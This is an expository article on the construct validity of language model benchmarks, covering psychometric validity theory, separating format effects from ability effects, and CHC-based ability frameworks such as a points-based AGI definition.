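# Construct validity of benchmarks for language model capabilities

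## What construct validity means for a benchmark score

A benchmark for language models is a set of questions or problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run their models on it and publish the results, and readers take the results as evidence of what a model can do, for example that it reasons better than its rivals or has a good memory. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score that way.

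The term comes from psychology, where testers met the same difficulty with people. Psychologists use the word construct for an ability or trait that nobody can observe directly and that testers infer from performance on many tasks. Reasoning ability is one example, since a tester sees only a person's answers to particular questions. The inference can fail even if every question is well written and every answer key is correct.

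For language models, a failed inference from a benchmark score to an ability can mislead people about other abilities too. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, points out that people who hear that a model "reasons" understand the word as they would for a person, and so expect related abilities as well. If the benchmark measured something narrower than reasoning, those expectations are unfounded.

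### From an ability to a claim

Researchers start with a construct, which is the ability they want to measure. They choose a task, meaning a kind of problem they expect to involve that ability, and write or collect items, which are the individual questions. They use a metric to turn each answer into a number, then combine the numbers into a score. Somebody then publishes a claim about the construct based on the score.

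*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) illustrates the chain with GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the items are school word problems with short answers. The metric is exact match, which gives credit only if an answer is identical to the one in the key.

Suppose a benchmark has 200 word problems graded by exact match, and a model gets 170 right, for a score of 85% (the numbers are invented). To conclude that the model is good at multi-step reasoning, a reader has to make four assumptions that can't be checked from the score alone: the problems require multi-step reasoning, they are a fair sample of such problems, exact match rejects only wrong answers, and the model did not see the problems during training.

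### The network around a construct

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave the classic account of how to defend such an inference. From 1950 to 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association had worked on what test makers should investigate before publishing a test, and "construct validity" was the main new term in its report.

Testers could already validate a test in two other ways. They could compare it with a criterion, an outcome that everyone accepts as the thing of interest, such as by checking scores on a multiple-choice spelling test against how well people spell when taking dictation. Or they could define the whole range of relevant questions and sample from it. Neither method is enough for anxiety or reasoning, because no single outcome or agreed set of questions fully defines either one.

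Cronbach and Meehl proposed defining a construct by the system of laws in which it occurs. They called this system a nomological network ("nomological" means having to do with laws). The laws can relate constructs to one another, constructs to observable things, or observable things to each other. At least some of the laws must involve observations, or no evidence could count against the network. A tester then checks whether scores behave as the network predicts.

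Cronbach and Meehl give a hypothetical example, with invented results, of a test X that is proposed as a measure of proneness to anxiety. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the two quantities have no straight-line relation.) This result alone is weak evidence, because X might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would sweat too. Other results help to separate the two interpretations. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a person is, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients with an anxiety diagnosis have the highest average score, and psychopathic personalities have the lowest. X has almost no relation to social class, vocational aims or values, although a measure of ambition should have some. Together,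 these results favor the anxiety interpretation over ambition, provided that the current theory of anxiety can accommodate all of them.

Construct validity is a matter of degree, and a tester can sometimes put rough bounds on it. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of creativity, where the theory defines creativity as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then 0.40 squared, or 16%, of the non-random spread in its scores has nothing to do with creativity. If it correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, then 0.60 squared, or 36%, is a tentative lower bound on the share that creativity explains. The estimated share is therefore between 36% and 84%. Reporting this range, wide as it is, is more useful than reporting that the test is valid.

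The same logic applies to models. Freiesleben draws on human psychology to sketch a small network for reasoning. Reasoning should correlate with working memory, the capacity to briefly hold and update information while pursuing a goal, and should be roughly independent of emotional intelligence. Suppose that, across a few dozen models, a new reasoning benchmark correlates 0.8 with another reasoning benchmark, 0.5 with a working memory test and 0.1 with an emotional intelligence test (all invented figures). The first two correlations are convergent evidence, because the score correlates with another measure of the same construct and with a measure of a theoretically related one. The third is discriminant evidence, because the score barely correlates with a measure of something different. If the third correlation were 0.75, the benchmark might be picking up something that helps on any test,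 such as the ability to follow instructions.

When a correlation departs from expectation, the network might also be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl admit that the tester cannot tell from the correlation alone whether the fault lies in one test, the other, or the theory of the construct. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because machine learning has only begun to develop careful habits of validation. That seems right as a rule of thumb, but the network in question describes people, and he accepts that reasoning may relate differently to a model's other abilities than to a person's. Correlations across models also depend on which models are in the sample. If the sample runs from very small models to very large ones, almost any two tests will correlate, because the large models do better at nearly everything.

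People who disagree about the network will also disagree about the validation. In Cronbach and Meehl's illustration, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault on others and a second includes repressed hostility, so the same evidence convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. The meaning of "reasoning" varies at least as much. A benchmark paper should therefore define what it claims to measure specifically enough that readers can reject the definition if they disagree with it.

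### Two ways for a score to mislead

By the 1990s, validity was usually taught as three separate kinds, content, criterion and construct, and test makers could offer one in place of another. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick criticized this view as fragmented. In his unified view, everything that bears on the meaning of a score is evidence about construct validity, including how well the items cover the subject and what the scores predict. He also named two major threats to validity and held that both affect every assessment.

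Construct underrepresentation is the failure of a test to cover important parts of the construct. Bean and colleagues give the example of mathematics benchmarks that reuse questions from the AIME, an American school competition. Contestants cannot use calculators, and the questions are written to keep the arithmetic easy. A score on these questions therefore does not measure calculation with awkward numbers. Bean and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models struggled with larger numbers, and the AIME questions cannot be used to test whether the newest models still do.

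Construct-irrelevant variance means differences in scores that come from something other than the intended construct. Messick divides it into two kinds. One is irrelevant difficulty, which makes scores too low, as when a science test is written in such hard prose that poor readers fail questions whose science they know. A strict output format can lower a language model's score in the same way. About a fifth of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a structured form such as JSON, a notation for data. A misplaced bracket in JSON can make the whole answer unreadable to the scoring program, so a model that solves the problem may get the same mark as one that can't.

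Irrelevant easiness makes scores too high. Messick's example is a reading test whose passage some test takers already know well. Language models learn from so much text that it can easily include test questions, sometimes with their answers, a problem researchers call contamination. Freiesleben notes that a score may then reflect memory for the answers rather than skill at the task.

Not all preparation is contamination, and Cronbach and Meehl give a way to tell the two apart, which they took from the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as their test score, the score should rise, but if it raises only the score, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Similarly, when a developer trains a model on thousands of competition problems, the question is whether the model also gets better at mathematics that looks nothing like a competition.

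### The same benchmark under different claims

What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Messick observes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, but is a proper part of the broader construct that American mathematics teachers called "mathematical power". He therefore treats validity as a property of what people take the scores to mean, not of the test itself.

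In an invented example, two models take 100 mathematics problems and have to answer in JSON. Model A solves 80 problems correctly but makes formatting errors in 20 of those answers, so it scores 60. Model B solves 65 correctly and formats every answer properly, so it scores 65. A reader who takes the score as a measure of mathematical reasoning will wrongly conclude that B is the better reasoner. An engineer who needs a component that solves such problems and passes the results to another program will correctly conclude that B is the better choice. The evidence supports the engineer's claim and undermines the reader's, so calling the benchmark "valid" is incomplete without naming the claim it is valid for.

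The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main American guide for test developers and users, lists five kinds of evidence that can bear on such a claim. Messick's list of aspects covers the same kinds of evidence.

- Content: whether the items are relevant to the construct and cover its important parts.
- Response process: whether test-takers reach their answers by using the ability in question, and not by recall or a shortcut.
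- Internal structure: whether the items, and the parts of the test, relate to one another as the theory of the construct predicts.
- Relations to other measures: whether scores agree with tests of the same construct, agree less with tests of different ones, and predict the outcomes they ought to predict.
- Consequences: what happens when people act on the scores, and whether any harm comes from a fault in the measurement.

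The last of these is the most disputed. Messick held that a bad outcome counts against a test's validity only when it results from one of his two threats, as it would if a company turned down a capable model because of its brackets. A firm may regret hiring by test score even though the test measured exactly what it should have. His sixth aspect is how far score meaning generalises across tasks, settings and groups. It includes reliability, or how consistent scores are across repeated runs, equivalent items or raters.

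No claim needs all of this evidence. Messick required a convincing argument that the available evidence justifies the interpretation, even though some is missing. He did not consider agreement with other tests or expert approval of the items sufficient on its own.

The American Psychological Association (APA) publishes the *Standards* jointly with two education organizations, the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). The latest English edition in AERA, APA and NCME's *Open Access files* is from 2014. The committee listed in AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) is revising the *Standards*.

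### Whether the ability has to exist

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) rejected this broad conception in *The Concept of Validity* and offered a much shorter definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Under this definition, the network of correlations doesn't determine whether a test is valid. Borsboom and colleagues want validation research to study how the attribute affects the scores, and they think the field was wrong to concentrate on how the attribute relates to other attributes.

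They object that a network of relations does not identify one particular thing. Many different things might be positively related to school grades and negatively related to crime, so a psychologist who defines intelligence as whatever has those relations has not said which of them the test measures. In their example, a thermometer works because temperature exists and moves the mercury. Cronbach and Meehl also used the thermometer, but to show how a concept develops. People began with a rough sense of hot and cold and found that a column of mercury gave more regular results. A theory of molecular motion eventually explained why, and the sense of touch, the original criterion, came to play only a minor role.

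The disagreement has practical effects when the test-taker is a language model. Suppose researchers test a set of models on ten reasoning benchmarks, and the scores correlate with each other and with other measures as the network predicts. Cronbach and Meehl would then see a strong case that the benchmarks measure reasoning ability. Borsboom and colleagues would still ask whether real differences in that ability produced the differences in scores. The correlations would look much the same if all ten benchmarks resembled exams and the high-scoring models had been trained on more worked exam solutions.

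Freiesleben favours the network account. He argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways people associate with reasoning. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal components, is the obvious field in which to look for such an attribute. But its clearest results concern narrow things, such as where a model stores facts about Paris or how it adds two numbers, and nobody has a comparable account of reasoning in general. A strict follower of Borsboom might conclude that people should stop attributing abilities to models on the basis of benchmarks. Freiesleben finds that too restrictive, since talk of abilities helps people describe and predict what models do.

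He also answers the complaint that networks fail to single anything out. Networks in psychology are thin because it is hard to get the same people to take dozens of tests. Researchers can run as many tests on a model as they like, so networks for models can be much denser and leave fewer candidates.

This is a good reply, but it does not fully answer the worry about exam solutions, because adding more tests helps only if the new ones differ from the old in the right way. Freiesleben's main argument against the causal account is that nobody can satisfy it yet. That is a stronger reason to be modest about claims that a benchmark measures reasoning than to adopt a definition of validity that is easier to meet. He grants that if an underlying cause exists, its effects should show the predicted correlations, so checking the network is worthwhile on either view.

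The two camps are closer on what researchers should do than their definitions suggest. Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching people work through a test as one of the best informal ways to find out what accounts for their scores. They noted that if students misread many of the questions on a supposed test of mathematics, a low score would mean something different. Messick thought that direct study of the processes behind responses was possibly the most illuminating evidence. Borsboom and colleagues would make it central to validation. All of them would accept evidence from someone who changes the wording of an item, or removes the one step that requires the ability, and then checks whether the model's success changes as predicted.

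### Ability and difficulty on one scale

So far "ability" has been a word. Psychometricians, the specialists in mental measurement, also give it a number, by means of item response theory, a family of models in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability and on properties of the item. In the simplest of them, known as the one-parameter or Rasch model, the only property of the item is its difficulty:

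P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here P is the probability of a correct answer, and exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and P depends only on the difference between them. When they are equal, P is one half. For a model with ability 1 and an item with difficulty 0 (both invented values), exp(−1) is about 0.37, so P is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. The model should get about 73 of every 100 items of that difficulty right.

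A high percent correct can mean that the test-taker is able or that the test is easy. Once enough test-takers have answered enough of the same items, the formula can distinguish the two because it estimates ability and difficulty separately. But it does not show what that ability is. Suppose the items are word problems and the benchmark now requires answers in JSON, which adds 1 to the difficulty of every item for this particular model (again an invented number). The gap between the model's ability and the items' difficulty shrinks to 0, and P falls from 0.73 to 0.5. A model with ability 0 and no trouble with JSON would also have a P of 0.5 on these items. An analyst who had only the scores would give the two models the same ability, although the first is better at mathematics. Running the same problems again and accepting answers in any form would reveal the difference.

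## Choosing whether to organise tests by format, by task or by ability

An analyst can tell that a model's errors come from JSON rather than mathematics only if the benchmark scores the two separately. Benchmark developers therefore have to decide early how to group items, because the groups determine which scores they can report and which claims they can defend.

A hypothetical test item gives a model a short passage with the times of three trains and asks it to pick, from four options, the train that reaches Leeds first. The item's format is a multiple-choice question over a passage. Its task, meaning the kind of work the model has to do, is journey planning. If tests are organised by ability, it could go under reasoning, or under working memory, since the model has to keep track of several times while comparing them. All of these labels are correct, but each groups the item with a different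 set of items.

In a test organised by format, a multiple-choice question about planning a journey sits with multiple-choice questions on any subject, and the section score measures how well a model answers questions in that format. In a test organised by task, it sits with other journey-planning items, and the score measures how well the model plans journeys. In a test organised by ability, it sits with items that may look quite different but that the builders believe draw on the same construct. They hope the score will also indicate how well the model does work that appears nowhere in the test. This claim is the most useful of the three and needs the most evidence.

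### What items in one format have in common

Researchers in natural language processing released so many question-answering datasets in the 2010s that some authors felt obliged to answer the complaint of "yet another QA dataset". In *Question Answering is a Format; When is it Useful?* (2019), Gardner, Berant and colleagues replied that question answering is a format, not a task. It is a way of posing a problem to a machine, and researchers can pose almost any problem that way. "What is 2 + 3?" and "Who killed JFK?", for example, have little in common except that both are questions.

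Gardner and colleagues also proposed a test for when the name "question answering" is informative, which is whether the problem stays essentially the same when every question in the dataset is replaced with an ID number. If it does, the task never required understanding the questions. Sentiment analysis, where a system decides whether a text is favourable, is the extreme case. Every item has the same question ("What's the sentiment?"), so one number could replace them all. In WikiReading, a system reads a Wikipedia page and fills in the fields of a database. A developer could write a question for each field, but a system with enough training data would memorise the questions, so Gardner and colleagues prefer to call this slot filling. The questions in CLEVR, a computer-generated set about images, combine their parts in many ways, and a system that saw only ID numbers would lose the structure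 that connects one question to the next. Gardner and colleagues admit that the line between cases like WikiReading and cases like CLEVR is fuzzy.

The test needs some adjustment for current models. In 2019 developers usually trained a system on thousands of examples from the same dataset, so it could learn what "question 7" meant. Language models today are often tested without such training, and they need the wording to identify the task. But a test builder can still ask whether the wording of the questions explains any of the difference in difficulty between items. If one instruction would serve for a whole section, the section should be named after whatever does vary.

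Gardner and colleagues find the question format useful in three situations. The first is when people actually ask the questions, as they do with a search engine. The second is when a researcher wants to probe a system's understanding of a passage or an image, because questions can cover many aspects of it and people with no training in linguistics can write them. The third is when a developer wants a system that has learned to answer questions to do better on a related problem, which rephrasing that problem as questions might achieve. This worked for closely related problems, but an attempt to pose translation, summarisation and other tasks all as question answering mostly made results worse. This third use matters less to test builders now, because language models take nearly every task as a written request.

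In their survey *QA Dataset Explosion*, Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2022) warn against treating "extractive" question answering, in which a system copies its answer from a passage, as a single problem. Datasets in that format can require very different kinds of work. Even within one dataset, items in the same format may test different abilities. They also note that in cloze items, which are sentences with a gap to fill, the missing word might complete a stock phrase, state a well-known fact, or depend on something that only the passage mentions. A model could fill the first kind of gap from its knowledge of idiom but the third only by reading the passage, yet both items would count equally towards a "cloze" score.

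Formats also limit what a test can cover. An extractive test takes less work to write, because someone has to write only the questions and the acceptable answers are easy to define. But the format suits facts that the passage states outright, and Rogers and colleagues say it is hard to use for an author's intentions or for conclusions the text leaves unstated. A reading test that used only this format would underrepresent reading, however many items it had.

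There are still good reasons to group tests by format, mainly that it makes marking easier. A program can mark ten thousand multiple-choice answers by comparing letters, and apply the same rule to history and chemistry. Bean and colleagues note that multiple choice is easy to score but open to gaming and rarely resembles real use, while free text is more realistic but takes more work to mark. Format is also the right grouping when the format itself is what matters. An engineer whose software has to read a model's JSON needs a score for valid JSON, and can interpret it without a theory of reasoning.

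### What a task score predicts

A task is more specific than a format. *Benchy* (Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026) describes a language for specifying benchmarks in which benchmark developers must name the task explicitly, because the form of the input and output does not determine it. A program that takes in text and returns text could be translating, summarising or answering a question.

One of their examples is reading invoices. The system receives an image and returns five fields: the invoice number, date, supplier, subtotal and total. The total has a weight of 5 and each of the others a weight of 1. A system that gets only the total right therefore scores 5/9 (about 0.56), higher than the 4/9 (about 0.44) for a system that gets everything except the total right. A bookkeeper might well endorse that ordering. The score reflects what the user cares about, but it doesn't show whether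 a system misread a digit or looked at the wrong line. Benchy records answers in the wrong form separately from wrong answers, which would have exposed the JSON problem, although neither adds anything to the overall score.

What a task score claims can be written down exactly. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, expresses average performance as a weighted sum, which in simplified notation is

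score = p₁ × r₁ + p₂ × r₂ + …

Each r is the system's expected result on one problem or kind of problem, and each p is its share of the work. Suppose that 90% of a firm's invoices are printed and 10% handwritten, and that a system's expected results are 0.95 on printed invoices and 0.50 on handwritten ones. The firm should expect 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.50, or about 0.91. A benchmark with equal numbers of each would give 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50, or about 0.73, which does not describe the firm's work. If the shares match the intended use, a task score needs very little theory, because nobody has to decide whether the system has anything like human perception or memory.

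Problems arise when people collect many tasks and treat the total as a measure of something general. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a Sesame Street book in which the monster Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything, with one room for carrots and another for things found on a wall. The paper's main examples are ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks whose creators presented it as a test of general language understanding.

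The creators of the GLUE benchmark informally surveyed colleagues and got 30 proposals, which they narrowed down mainly on practical grounds, such as licences, awkward file formats and whether systems still had room to improve. They ended up with two tasks on single sentences, two on similarity and paraphrase, and four on inference between sentences. Raji and colleagues object that this selection doesn't map out the skills that understanding requires, and that it tests them in much the same way throughout. For instance, it leaves out pragmatics, the study of how context affects meaning. When a Microsoft model passed the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, in January 2021, the company called the result "an important milestone toward general AI".

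Averaging across tasks creates another problem, which Raji and colleagues illustrate with an example from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff. An accuracy of 80% may be good enough for classifying irises, but someone deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat wants at least 99%. Accuracy has the same range on both tasks, but a given score means something different on each, so the average has no clear meaning.

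Raji and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should test concrete, well-scoped tasks in a stated context, and that researchers studying broad abilities should use other methods, including systematically constructed sets of test items. They doubt that any fixed dataset can measure a general capability, but they would have expected a serious attempt to choose tasks systematically or by reference to a theory of the abilities in question. People who want to organise tests by ability propose roughly this approach.

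### The argument for abilities

Hernández-Orallo, in a paper that began as a 2014 lecture, argues that the choice depends on the kind of system being tested. A specialised system needs task-oriented evaluation, because users want to know how well it does the one job it was built for. A general system needs ability-oriented evaluation, because users will give it work that nobody has listed. He defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows an individual to perform well across a range of information-processing tasks. He therefore treats abilities as the constructs and tasks as the instruments that measure them.

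He objects to judging general systems by lists of tasks because a "big switch" can do well on any list. A robot that recognises whether it is facing a chessboard or a bridge table and then starts the appropriate program would do well at both games but have no skill that carried over to a third. When he wrote, nearly every successful AI system did one thing. His argument applies to far more systems now, because language models do many things, including some their developers never planned for.

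Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, make the same case under the name of construct-oriented evaluation and claim three advantages for it. The first is predictive power. BIG-Bench's more than 200 tasks include some medical ones, but a general medical assistant will meet situations that no list contains. Wang and colleagues argue that if the assistant has proved excellent at communication, clinical reasoning and problem solving, one can confidently predict that it will do the job well, even in forms of medical practice that do not exist yet. The second is explanatory power. A profile of abilities might explain why a system scored low on a task, and so show its developers what to fix. The third is quality assurance, because psychometrics has systematic ways to check a test's reliability and validity. Builders can also run many of those checks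 on tests organised by task, so this is less of a reason to group items by ability.

Wang and co-authors claim more about prediction than their evidence supports. Their evidence that constructs predict outcomes comes from people, whose cognitive abilities help to predict school grades and whose personality traits help to predict health and job satisfaction. For language models, they cite an analysis of 29 models on 27 tasks, in which three underlying variables accounted for a high proportion of the differences in scores. But summarising existing scores is easier than predicting results on a new kind of work. Hernández-Orallo, one of the co-authors, had also pointed out that an ability may be necessary for a task without being sufficient, as spatial ability is for driving. Similarly, a medical assistant might reason very well but not know the right dose for a child. So a low ability score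 predicts failure on tasks that need the ability much more reliably than a high score predicts success.

Grouping tests by ability also assumes that the chosen abilities describe models at all. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) list reliance on theories of human psychology as a limitation of this approach, since those theories may not fit general-purpose systems. Wang and colleagues warn against simply giving models tests made for people, and would accept constructs that are not human-like. This answers the objection that they treat models as people, but test builders still have to find out which constructs apply.

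Naming a section after an ability does not show that its tests measure that ability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 published benchmarks, dropped eight that gave unusable rankings, and sorted the rest by the concept each one purports to measure. Discriminant evidence was often missing. For example, rankings from reasoning benchmarks matched those from knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they matched each other. Only summarisation was distinct from the other capability concepts.

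Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two possible explanations for why scores rise and fall together across subjects. Models might have some underlying general capability, or AI companies might work on every subject separately before each release, for example by buying training data for each one. In the second case, the scores would move together even if the abilities were quite distinct. The overlap that Desai and colleagues found therefore does not prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a model. But anyone who publishes separate scores for them needs evidence that the scores can diverge.

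### Where the approaches complement each other

Few of these writers think that one scheme should replace the others everywhere. Hernández-Orallo considers task-specific evaluation right for applications in engineering and medicine. Wang and colleagues want the field to move towards constructs, but they concede that it is reasonable to test an algorithm on driving if the goal is safe driving. They would test spatial reasoning when someone wants to know about several tasks that depend on it, such as navigating a new place, recognising a rotated shape and drawing plans for an engine.

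Burden and colleagues surveyed over 125 papers on AI evaluation and sorted them into six paradigms. About 57% of the papers were conventional benchmarking, which compares systems on a standard set of problems, and 12% were construct-oriented. They say that benchmarking offers fair comparison and clear metrics, while construct-oriented measurements depend less on the particular items and carry over better to real use. They write that techniques from several paradigms "can (and should) be combined when appropriate", though developers seldom do this except to pair capability benchmarks with safety tests. Hernández-Orallo also co-wrote this survey, so it is not an independent assessment of his proposal.

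One of their minor findings was that an evaluation's format, meaning whether systems choose among given answers or produce their own, did not help to tell the paradigms apart. Researchers with quite different aims use both formats. A builder who has chosen an ability therefore still has to choose a format.

A research programme can include questions about both tasks and abilities, as Epoch AI's list does. One question is whether AI can do a person's job. Here the list mentions the Remote Labor Index, in which human graders compare a system's work on real freelance projects with a professional's. Another is whether a system can improve at something through repeated attempts, which is closer to an ability and would matter in many jobs. Researchers can use each kind of test to check the other. For example, a useful score for learning from experience should help predict which systems improve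 at work that is new to them.

### Crossing ability with format

A test that combines several schemes should not measure one ability in one format and a second ability in a different format. In an invented example of what can go wrong, two models take a test of reasoning and working memory. Half the items for each ability are multiple choice and half are free response. The items in the two formats are otherwise equally hard, and every score is out of 100.

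| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Reasoning, free response | Working memory, multiple choice | Working memory, free response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 80 | 50 |
| Model B | 85 | 85 | 55 | 55 |

Models A and B both average 70, so an overall score would show no difference between them. When the tests are grouped by format, A scores 85 on multiple choice and 55 on free response, while B scores 70 on each. This shows that A depends heavily on having options to choose from. When the tests are grouped by ability, A scores 75 on reasoning and 65 on memory, while B scores 85 and 55, so B looks like the better reasoner and A seems to have the better memory.

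Suppose the builders had saved money by testing reasoning only with multiple choice and memory only with free response. Model A would lead on reasoning, 90 to 85, and trail on memory, 50 to 55. Both rankings would be reversed, even though neither model had changed and every answer had been graded correctly.

Across the full table, A scores 10 points lower on memory than on reasoning, and 30 points lower when it has to write its own answers. The cheaper test measures reasoning with multiple choice and memory with free response, so the two losses add up and A's memory score is 40 points below its reasoning score. B's gap is 30 points, all of it due to ability. A reader who sees only these two gaps can't tell how much of either comes from ability and how much from format. The opposite pairing, with reasoning in free response and memory in multiple choice, would rank the models correctly but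 increase each 10-point lead to 25 points.

Testing every ability in every format makes it possible to separate the effects of ability and format on scores. Psychologists have used this idea since 1959, when Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring each of several traits by each of several methods. Desai and colleagues explain that researchers can then check whether measurements of the same trait agree across methods, and whether a shared method makes measurements of different traits look more alike than they should.

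However, crossing doesn't produce a pure measure of ability. In the table, A scores higher than B on both abilities in multiple choice but lower on both in free response. A leads in memory overall only because the average weights the two formats equally. For a user whose work is 90% free response, A's memory score would be 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 80 = 53, while B's would still be 55. The builders should publish all four scores so that readers can see that A's lead in memory depends on the format, whereas B's reasoning score is the same in both.

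Reversals like this happen with real models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave models 200 puzzles that required them to infer the rule behind a grid of symbols and supply the missing entry. When the models chose from eight options, Grok 4 Fast got 69% right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 56% and GPT-5 got 54%. When they had to write the entry themselves, GPT-5 came first with 60.5%, Grok 4 Fast got 55.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 got 38.5%. Each model took the puzzles once in each format, and a rise as small as GPT-5's could be chance, but Claude's fall is too large for that. The researchers had switched off extended reasoning for Claude and Grok on these puzzles, so the scores are a poor guide to which model reasons best. They are better evidence that format matters, because each model's settings were the same in both formats.

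Desai and colleagues found a related pattern across whole benchmarks. They studied benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests) to see what predicted whether two benchmarks would rank models similarly. Sharing a scoring format was a stronger predictor than sharing a concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they reduced format to two categories, graded by a language model or not, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared. Much of the format effect may therefore come from using a model as the judge. Nobody designed these benchmarks to test every concept in every format, so concept and format overlap in the data, and a regression can only partly separate them.

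A crossed test costs more because it needs more items. Five abilities in three formats make fifteen combinations, and at 100 items each (an invented but modest figure) that is 1,500 items, many of them in formats that are expensive to mark. Some combinations may be impossible to write well, such as testing whether a model can infer an author's unstated intention when the answer must be copied from the passage. A builder who can afford only one format can still run a useful test by narrowing the claim to "reasoning on multiple-choice items". If there is money for a second format, it is better to test every ability in both formats, even with fewer items in each combination, than to give each ability its own format.

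## Choosing and defining the abilities to measure

Benchmark builders can take the abilities they test from a theory of cognition, or they can look for them in models' scores. The second approach is to run many models on many tests and find groups of tests on which the same models do well, usually with factor analysis, which explains correlations among many scores by a few underlying variables. A theory defines the abilities before anyone writes a test item, but the available theories describe people. Grouping tests by models' scores avoids this problem, but someone still has to work out what each group has in common, and the analysis can't find an ability that none of the tests required.

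Several benchmark builders have borrowed the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which summarizes patterns in people's scores on ability tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces the theory to more than a century of factor analysis of such scores.

### The CHC theory of human abilities

CHC theory arranges abilities in three levels. At the top is a general factor, called g, which reflects the fact that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Below it are broad abilities, and below those are narrow ones such as induction or memory span. *M3GIA* (2024), which describes a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, puts the current count at 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones. Four of the broad abilities matter most here:

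- Fluid reasoning is solving new problems by finding relations and rules, with little help from prior knowledge.
- Comprehension-knowledge, also called crystallized intelligence, is the knowledge and skill that a person has built up through learning and experience.
- Short-term or working memory is holding information for a short time and updating it while pursuing a goal.
- Processing speed is doing simple cognitive tasks quickly.

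Psychologists distinguish processing speed, fluid reasoning and knowledge partly because they change differently with age. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, summarise studies in which processing speed peaks at 18 or 19, and fluid reasoning peaks and declines earlier than knowledge does. If a single ability determined all the scores, they should rise and fall together. Researchers can't get this kind of evidence for language models, because models do not age.

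Psychologists have long disagreed about g, the top level. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), reactions divided along similar lines when researchers claimed in 2023 that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence. Hernández-Orallo noticed that some of the broad abilities roughly correspond to areas in a typical AI textbook, such as reasoning, learning and perception.

Test builders who agree on the theory can still choose different abilities to measure. The M3GIA benchmark covers five broad abilities: fluid reasoning, comprehension-knowledge, mathematics, reading and writing, and visual processing. The M3GIA paper notes that these closely match the five factors of the Stanford-Binet, a well-known intelligence test. But the Stanford-Binet includes working memory where M3GIA has reading and writing.

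### Ten components worth ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a measurable definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term people use for many kinds of highly capable system. They define it as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. They derived ten components from the broad abilities in Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which the psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author, helped develop, and gave each component 10 points out of 100.

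| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The scheme is a set of task descriptions with example questions, not a fixed dataset. Anyone can grade a model by hand, using the best tests available at the time, and two graders may reach different totals. For example, in on-the-spot reasoning, which is close to CHC's fluid reasoning, a model earns 2 points for deduction if it matches the human accuracy of 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic questions, and has not memorised the answers. Induction is worth 4 points. The team tests it with private sets of Raven's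 matrices, grid puzzles like those that Haznitrama and colleagues gave to models, and presents them both in words and as pictures. In each version, a model gets 1 point if it reaches the 50th percentile of human performance and 2 if it reaches the 90th. The other points are for understanding what other people believe (2), planning (1), and working out a sorting rule that changes without warning (1). GPT-5 missed half of the induction points and the point for the changing rule.

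Cut-offs like these discard information. A model's score stays the same as it improves from the 51st to the 89th percentile on the matrices, then rises by a point at the 90th.

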